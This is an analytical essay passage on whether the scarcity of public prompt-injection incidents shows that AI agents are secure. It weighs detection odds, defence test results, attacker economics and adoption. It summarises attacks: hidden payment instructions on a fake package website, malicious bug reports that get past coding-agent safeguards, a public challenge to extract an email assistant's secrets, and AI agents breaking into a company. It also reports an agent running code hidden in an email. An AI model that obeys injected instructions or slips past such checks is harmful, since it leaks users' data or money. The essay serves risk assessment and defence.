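Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers below are invented. For a quiet theft of files through an office assistant, suppose they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product, *r*, is then 0.03, and fifty such attacks would produce no reports about 22% of the time. For a large and visible loss, such as an agent emptying a company's accounts, suppose they are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Then *r* is about 0.5, and five such attacks would produce no reports about 3% of the time.

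| Number of attacks | Chance of no report: quiet thefts | Chance of no report: large, visible losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 86% | 3% |
| 20 | 54% | Almost zero |
| 50 | 22% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 5% | Almost zero |

The absence of public reports is still some evidence against quiet thefts. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that there had been no thefts or fifty, and ruled out any other number, should lower the probability of fifty from 50% to about 18% after seeing no reports. If the alternatives are instead zero and five large losses, the same calculation lowers the probability of five to about 3%.

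The low values assumed for quiet thefts are plausible. Dragos, which planted secrets in prompts, found intruders at three AI hosting companies that were reportedly unaware of the intrusions. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that conventional attacks using previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, so an attack that began this year might not come to light until next year.

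Even a widely known attack can be difficult to trace, as with Cline. A company could announce that an intruder had copied its files and never learn that its own AI assistant had sent them. The public record may therefore already contain a serious prompt injection reported as an ordinary breach.

By September 2025, 22 of the more than 700 organisations that the Drift theft may have affected, or about 3%, had publicly confirmed that they were affected. This suggests that a *p* of 0.2 is not absurdly low, but it is not an estimate of *p*, because some of the other organisations may not have been affected. Most laws that require companies to report an incident do not require them to tell the public.

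### When attacks are not independent

The formula assumes that the outcome of each attack is independent of the others, which is often unrealistic. If fifty thefts go through the same assistant and its vendor keeps no useful logs, all fifty may go unnoticed for the same reason.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that attackers have concentrated on applications where nobody could detect them, so that *r* is zero, and a 20% chance that *r* is 0.15 for every attack. The average is still 0.03, but the chance of hearing nothing about fifty attacks rises from 22% to 80%. These numbers are also invented, but uncertainty about detection generally makes a long silence about real attacks more likely when the same weakness affects every attack.

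Reports can also arrive together because once someone has found one attack, other people know what to look for. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, helped prompt the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. The first confirmed theft through an office assistant could similarly lead vendors to search old logs and find many more.

Attacks with many victims are much harder to keep quiet. If each of 700 victims had only a 1% chance of going public, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would go public is 99.9%. That figure is too high because companies often wait for the same vendor or follow similar legal advice. It also applies only to victims who know they are victims. Still, a campaign that visibly harmed hundreds of companies would probably become public within months.

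### Reasons to stay silent or exaggerate

A company that has lost data may worry about lawsuits and its reputation. MITRE runs a scheme through which organisations can share AI incidents anonymously, and it asks for as little information as possible to encourage more reports. Christina Liaghati, who leads MITRE's work on trustworthy and secure AI, told IT Brew (2024) that the scheme lets organisations share incidents without worrying about reputational damage. It grew out of two years of sharing among organisations that work with MITRE on ATLAS. Such sharing is useful for the participants, but it means that some people in the industry may know about attacks that outsiders cannot count.

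Some attackers benefit from publicity. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that works on cyber operations for the US military and government, announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic in under 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents got in through flaws in third-party business software and reached salary information and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed the break-in, but described the access as limited and said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything the agents had done.

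Both companies had a financial interest in how the story sounded, since Cathedral sells such work and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The basic facts are still fairly reliable because both companies agreed on them. The case became public partly because the intruder wanted credit. A thief who wants to stay hidden won't publicize an attack, so competition among security companies for publicity makes reports more likely only when an outsider has the evidence.

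Labels can also overstate an incident's connection to AI. *Singapore's First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026) describes a leak that happened because someone deployed AI-written code without testing it properly. The label is defensible because AI contributed to the mistake, but the leak should not count as an attack on an AI application, and it is not evidence about prompt injection.

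Because there is pressure to exaggerate attacks, the public is less likely to have missed a spectacular one. Stolen cryptocurrency leaves a public record, deleted files stop people from working, and journalists and security companies would compete to explain either. The lack of such a case is good evidence that prompt injection has caused few large, visible losses, and perhaps none.

The same reasoning works badly for the theft of confidential information from one company at a time. Copying an email leaves the original in place, so the victim of an attack like EchoLeak might not notice anything wrong. The public record is consistent with no such thefts or with dozens, and a single theft of merger plans could be a major loss.

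## Whether attackers have had the means and the motive

A lack of reported major losses from prompt injection is reassuring only if attackers could have caused such losses and wanted to. Criminals want money and access, and they have already taken both from AI products by other means. It is less clear that they have wanted to use prompt injection, or that it would have worked.

Attackers have had workable methods since at least 2025, when researchers published EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. A method that works on one product may also work on others. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports a weakness shared by coding agents from four of the largest vendors.

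Some criminals have tried to attack applications built on language models. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) summarises research from July in which the security company Zscaler documented two live campaigns against coding agents. In one, a website for a nonexistent Python package contained hidden instructions to make a payment. Only four of the 26 models tested made the payment, but keeping a web page online costs almost nothing.

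Attackers therefore had the means, at least against some products. Apart from the possibility that thefts went unnoticed, the lack of a major public case has four common explanations: defences work, criminals have cheaper methods, agents are too new, or organisations have been lucky. These explanations have very different implications for the future.

### Tests of defences

The best evidence that defences work is an outside evaluation in which all 720 injection attempts against Claude Code failed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. The agent was in auto mode, in which a classifier checks its actions before they run. Most of the resistance came from the models themselves, since the average success rate without the extra safeguards was only 0.09%, or about two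 successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set.

The 6,000 or so failed emails that Willison (2026) reported came from a public challenge. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an assistant built on OpenClaw an email address, a file of secrets and 15 lines of security instructions. He then invited readers of a technology forum to extract the secrets, and they sent 4,000 emails in the first three days.

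Zero successes do not mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

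When no attempt has succeeded, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.4% for 720 attempts and 0.05% for 6,000. Even 0.05% might not be low enough, because an attacker who sent 10,000 emails, each with an independent 0.05% chance of success, would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

But the attempts in these tests were not independent. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, running each scenario ten times adds little information. Counting the 72 scenarios as independent trials, instead of all 720 attempts, gives an upper bound of about 4%.

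Figures reproduced in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) suggest that successes cluster in this way. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20%. Some attacks apparently work fairly often and others almost never. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15.

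The emails in the challenge also affected one another. Someone replying to the challenge's announcement (cuchoi, 2026) predicted that the assistant would read many attacks at once and that the crude ones would make the subtle ones more obvious. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant started skipping emails, and around the 500th it recorded in its notes that the volume suggested a security exercise. An assistant in an ordinary mailbox would not have that clue. Irarrázaval points out that most people made one-off attempts, and thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

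The rule of three does not apply to an attacker who adapts, because it estimates how often attacks like the ones in the test succeed. A real attacker can practise on their own account, as Radware did with ShadowLeak, and send the victim only a version that works. The danger then depends on whether a working attack exists and how long it takes to find, and a low average success rate for other people's attacks is weak evidence about either. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not tailored to the models in the results.

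Johann Rehberger's August 2026 attack on the same product worked in most of a small number of runs. It does not contradict the figure of zero, because it was not among the 72 scenarios and was not strictly a prompt injection. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on the grounds that auto mode is a best-effort convenience and not a security guarantee. For real protection, Anthropic recommended isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. That advice is sensible, but customers who had seen only the figure of zero could easily have expected more from auto mode.

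Results for other products and tests are much worse:

- In the test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the nearest equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI has since updated that mode, and Anthropic is a competitor.
- TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how an agent called Manus warned its owner about a malicious email only after running the code hidden in it. The researchers reported the flaw, and it no longer works.
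- Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, summarises a study by Singh, Yang and Chen, who gave malicious bug reports to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. Across 4,176 runs, 66.5% of the malicious reports got past every safeguard.

The gap between zero and 66.5% is probably due largely to the task. A developer who asks an agent to resolve a bug report wants it to follow the report, so a check for actions that depart from the user's request is less likely to catch an attack. Willison raised a similar concern about the 720 attempts. He wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions call for a second, malicious package.

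An even bigger problem for this explanation is that the defences are recent. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for many customers only in August. In June, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that could carry stolen data. Willison liked its design, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings still lacked robust protection against a determined attacker. These defences may help to explain a quiet autumn in 2026, but not the quiet of 2023 to 2025, when models were much easier to fool.

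### Cheaper ways to steal

A criminal with a working password can log in, and has little reason to try to extract secrets through an email assistant. Verizon's 2026 study of breaches found that the most common way in was to exploit a software vulnerability, and such an exploit usually works the same way on every unpatched machine.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied records that attackers' AI tools had left behind. One attacker, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate developer, used AI to build on public research into React2Shell, a known flaw in common web software. The system scanned the internet for vulnerable servers, ran commands on them and collected passwords, cloud keys and source code. One folder of the results held 3,048 source files.

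Talos also describes an experienced bulk mailer with limited programming skills. He had an AI model build a system to send real messages to tens of millions of old addresses and find out which still worked. The messages looked like routine privacy notices and did not ask for passwords, but they would produce a list of working addresses, which a phishing campaign needs.

Attackers can also easily turn stolen credentials into money. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* lists code theft, extortion, partnerships with ransomware groups and cryptocurrency mining as ways to do so. It cites Wiz's finding that attackers used credentials within hours of their theft by TeamPCP, the group behind the first LiteLLM compromise.

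Criminals use these methods even when their target is an AI product. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes an October 2026 attack that did not require prompt injection. Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, had exposed an access key belonging to the code editor Cursor. The attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions, found more credentials in them and eventually put an altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension tried to install a back door on users' computers. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

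| Method | What the attacker needs | What success brings | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Working addresses and a plausible message | A password or a logged-in session | Two-factor authentication, or a suspicious recipient |
| Stolen keys and passwords | A place where someone has left them | Direct access, often to several systems | Cancelling the credential |
| Known software flaws | A public description and a scanner | Control of a server and the secrets on it | Installing the update |
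| Prompt injection | A method that works on the victim's assistant, and a victim who uses it in the right way | Whatever the assistant can read or do at that moment | A model that resists, or a blocked route for the data |

None of these reports gives a cost per successful theft, so the methods can be compared only by what each requires. On that basis, injection looks like the worse choice for a criminal who wants money from anyone. It might suit a spy who wants one company's files, since an email to an assistant leaves no malware and may arouse less suspicion than a strange login. But a spy would also be the attacker most likely to keep a success quiet.

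Some evidence contradicts the claim that injection is too expensive. By the summer of 2026, sellers were offering injection tools for around $150 a month, and the Instagram hackers only had to ask politely. Schneier argues in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) that many other tactics would work on such a chatbot and that nobody can block them as a class. The Instagram takeovers are not good evidence for his general claim, because Meta could add the missing check that allowed them, but they show that criminals will exploit an AI product when it is the easiest route.

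For ordinary crime, the most convincing of the four explanations is that criminals had easier ways to get money. This weakens the argument from silence, because their inaction is then little evidence of how well AI applications would withstand a serious attack. Those other ways may not stay easier, since better login security makes passwords harder to exploit and each new account a user connects to an assistant makes the assistant a more valuable target.

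### How new the agents are

Alex Komoroske, a technologist, and Sander Schulhoff, a prompt injection researcher, are associated with the view that there has been no massive attack because adoption is still early, not because the systems are secure. An attacker using prompt injection can steal only what the agent can reach, and until recently few people gave agents much access. Criminals also have little reason to specialise in attacking a product with few users.

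Adoption has been rapid. OpenClaw was about two months old at the end of January 2026. Krebs (2026) reported in March that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, had registered more than 1.5 million of them in less than a week. That figure is a poor measure of how many people were exposed, since one person can register many agents, and an agent with a Moltbook account may not have access to anyone's email.

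A consumer survey by Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts. The quoted passage doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all consumers or only of those who use agents. Either way, giving agents access to email is no longer rare among users. Microsoft also has about 30 million paid Copilot seats, many presumably at companies with secrets worth stealing.

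The adoption explanation was therefore strong in 2024 but is getting weaker. Attackers have been quick to exploit new AI products. The Instagram takeovers began less than seven weeks after Meta launched its support assistant, and someone sent Cline a bug report containing injected instructions 38 days after its maintainers started using Claude to sort reports. If tens of millions of office assistants were easy to exploit for profit, it would be surprising that nobody has been caught doing it on a large scale. Low adoption is still a good explanation for agents that can spend money, because fewer people have trusted them to do so.

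If Komoroske and Schulhoff are right that limited adoption has held attacks back, confirmed thefts should become more common as agents gain access to more accounts. Several more years of growth without such thefts would be strong evidence against their view, provided that companies had kept records good enough to reveal any thefts.

### Luck and the normalization of deviance

Organisations may also have been using agents unsafely without consequences. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for a process she identified in the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which killed all seven crew members. NASA officials had repeatedly approved launches despite a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets (Wright, 2025, *Normalization of Deviance*).

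Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how this happened. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance*, damage to the seals was at first an anomaly. Engineers judged it acceptable, and it then became part of the standard against which they judged the next launch. No single decision looked reckless. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as one in eight per flight.

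Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red in December 2025. He argues that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger important actions because it usually goes well. He says they then relax their supervision and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. He considers it especially dangerous when vendors ship insecure default settings while warning customers that the product might be compromised.

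Data from Anthropic suggest that users become careless. They approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline over a session is what we would expect from Vaughan's idea.

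Vendors sometimes rely on the same habits. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that could expose a developer's passwords and keys if the developer opened a malicious project and clicked a link. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the researchers' reports because their tools first ask developers whether they trust a project. The researcher Gal Weizman replied that refusing makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". At the end of October, two of the five products he had tested still had no fix.

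The comparison with Challenger is imperfect, however. NASA's engineers could see damage to the seals before the disaster, whereas a company whose assistant has never leaked anything may have no comparable warning. Vendors have also acted on many demonstrations by blocking routes for stolen data and training more resistant models. And the shuttle could be destroyed in a single flight, while many prompt injections would steal a few files from one victim, so the result could be a long series of small thefts without any disaster.

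Luck is also too easy an explanation, because it fits a quiet period of any length. Supporting it requires evidence of near misses. The altered Cline release, which carried a largely harmless payload, is one example, but a single case does not establish that luck explains the whole record.

### Willison's "Challenger disaster"

In January 2026, Willison forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, 2026). He drew on Rehberger's essay and on his own habits. He too was letting agents run with almost unlimited control of his computer, and he felt safer each time nothing went wrong. The worst version he imagined was a worm that would infect developers' computers through prompt injection and add itself to the software packages they publish.

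Willison admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing injection attack, and that none had happened. This should reduce confidence in the forecast. If the chance had been 50% in each half-year, four half-years in a row without such an attack would occur only about 6% of the time. The chance may have risen since then, because a coding agent in 2026 can do far more damage than a chatbot could in 2023.

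The forecast had not come true by December 2026. In August, Willison wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. The Cline attack came closest, but it did little harm and did not spread by itself. The attackers behind the LiteLLM compromises and the altered Claude Code extension used stolen credentials, and no attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

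Willison did not say how large a disaster would have to be to count. His headline prediction mentions coding agent security in general, so a generous reader might include the altered extension if it turned out to have compromised thousands of machines. But the rest of his argument is about people trusting agents that attackers can manipulate. A fair test would require that a manipulated coding agent was an important cause, and that many people or at least one major organisation had serious, confirmed losses.

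If the year ends without such an event, the forecast will have failed. That would be weaker evidence against his underlying concern, because a disaster in March 2027 would miss the deadline but still show that the concern was justified. Much stronger evidence against the concern would be records of attackers making sustained attempts on widely used agents and failing, or a few more years in which people gave agents greater access and careful investigations found no serious thefts.

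### From a quiet past to a safe future

Even if no major attack has happened yet, applications will stay safe only if whatever prevented one continues. Effective defences could keep preventing attacks if they keep up with new methods and reach most products. If attackers have chosen other targets or methods because they are easier, AI applications are protected only while that remains true. If there has been no major attack because adoption is recent or because of luck, more attacks should be expected.

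Rapid growth also makes the past a small sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of agents with access to private data doubles every six months and the risk per agent stays constant. Three-quarters of the exposure so far would have come in the latest year, and the next year would bring three times as much as the entire past.

In that case, a short period of fast growth without a major attack would not rule out several in the following year. By the rule of three, if there have been no major attacks so far, the 95% upper bound on the expected number over that period is about three. With three times as much exposure, the bound for the next year is about nine. This is not a forecast, since the true number could be close to zero and better defences could reduce the risk per agent.

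Vendors could narrow the range of explanations by publishing how many injections their systems block, how many they later find to have succeeded, and how many customers run agents without the newest protections. Many serious attempts with very few successes would be good evidence that the defences work. If there were hardly any attempts, it would be more likely that attackers have easier methods or that adoption is too recent, and criminals would not yet have tested the defences much.
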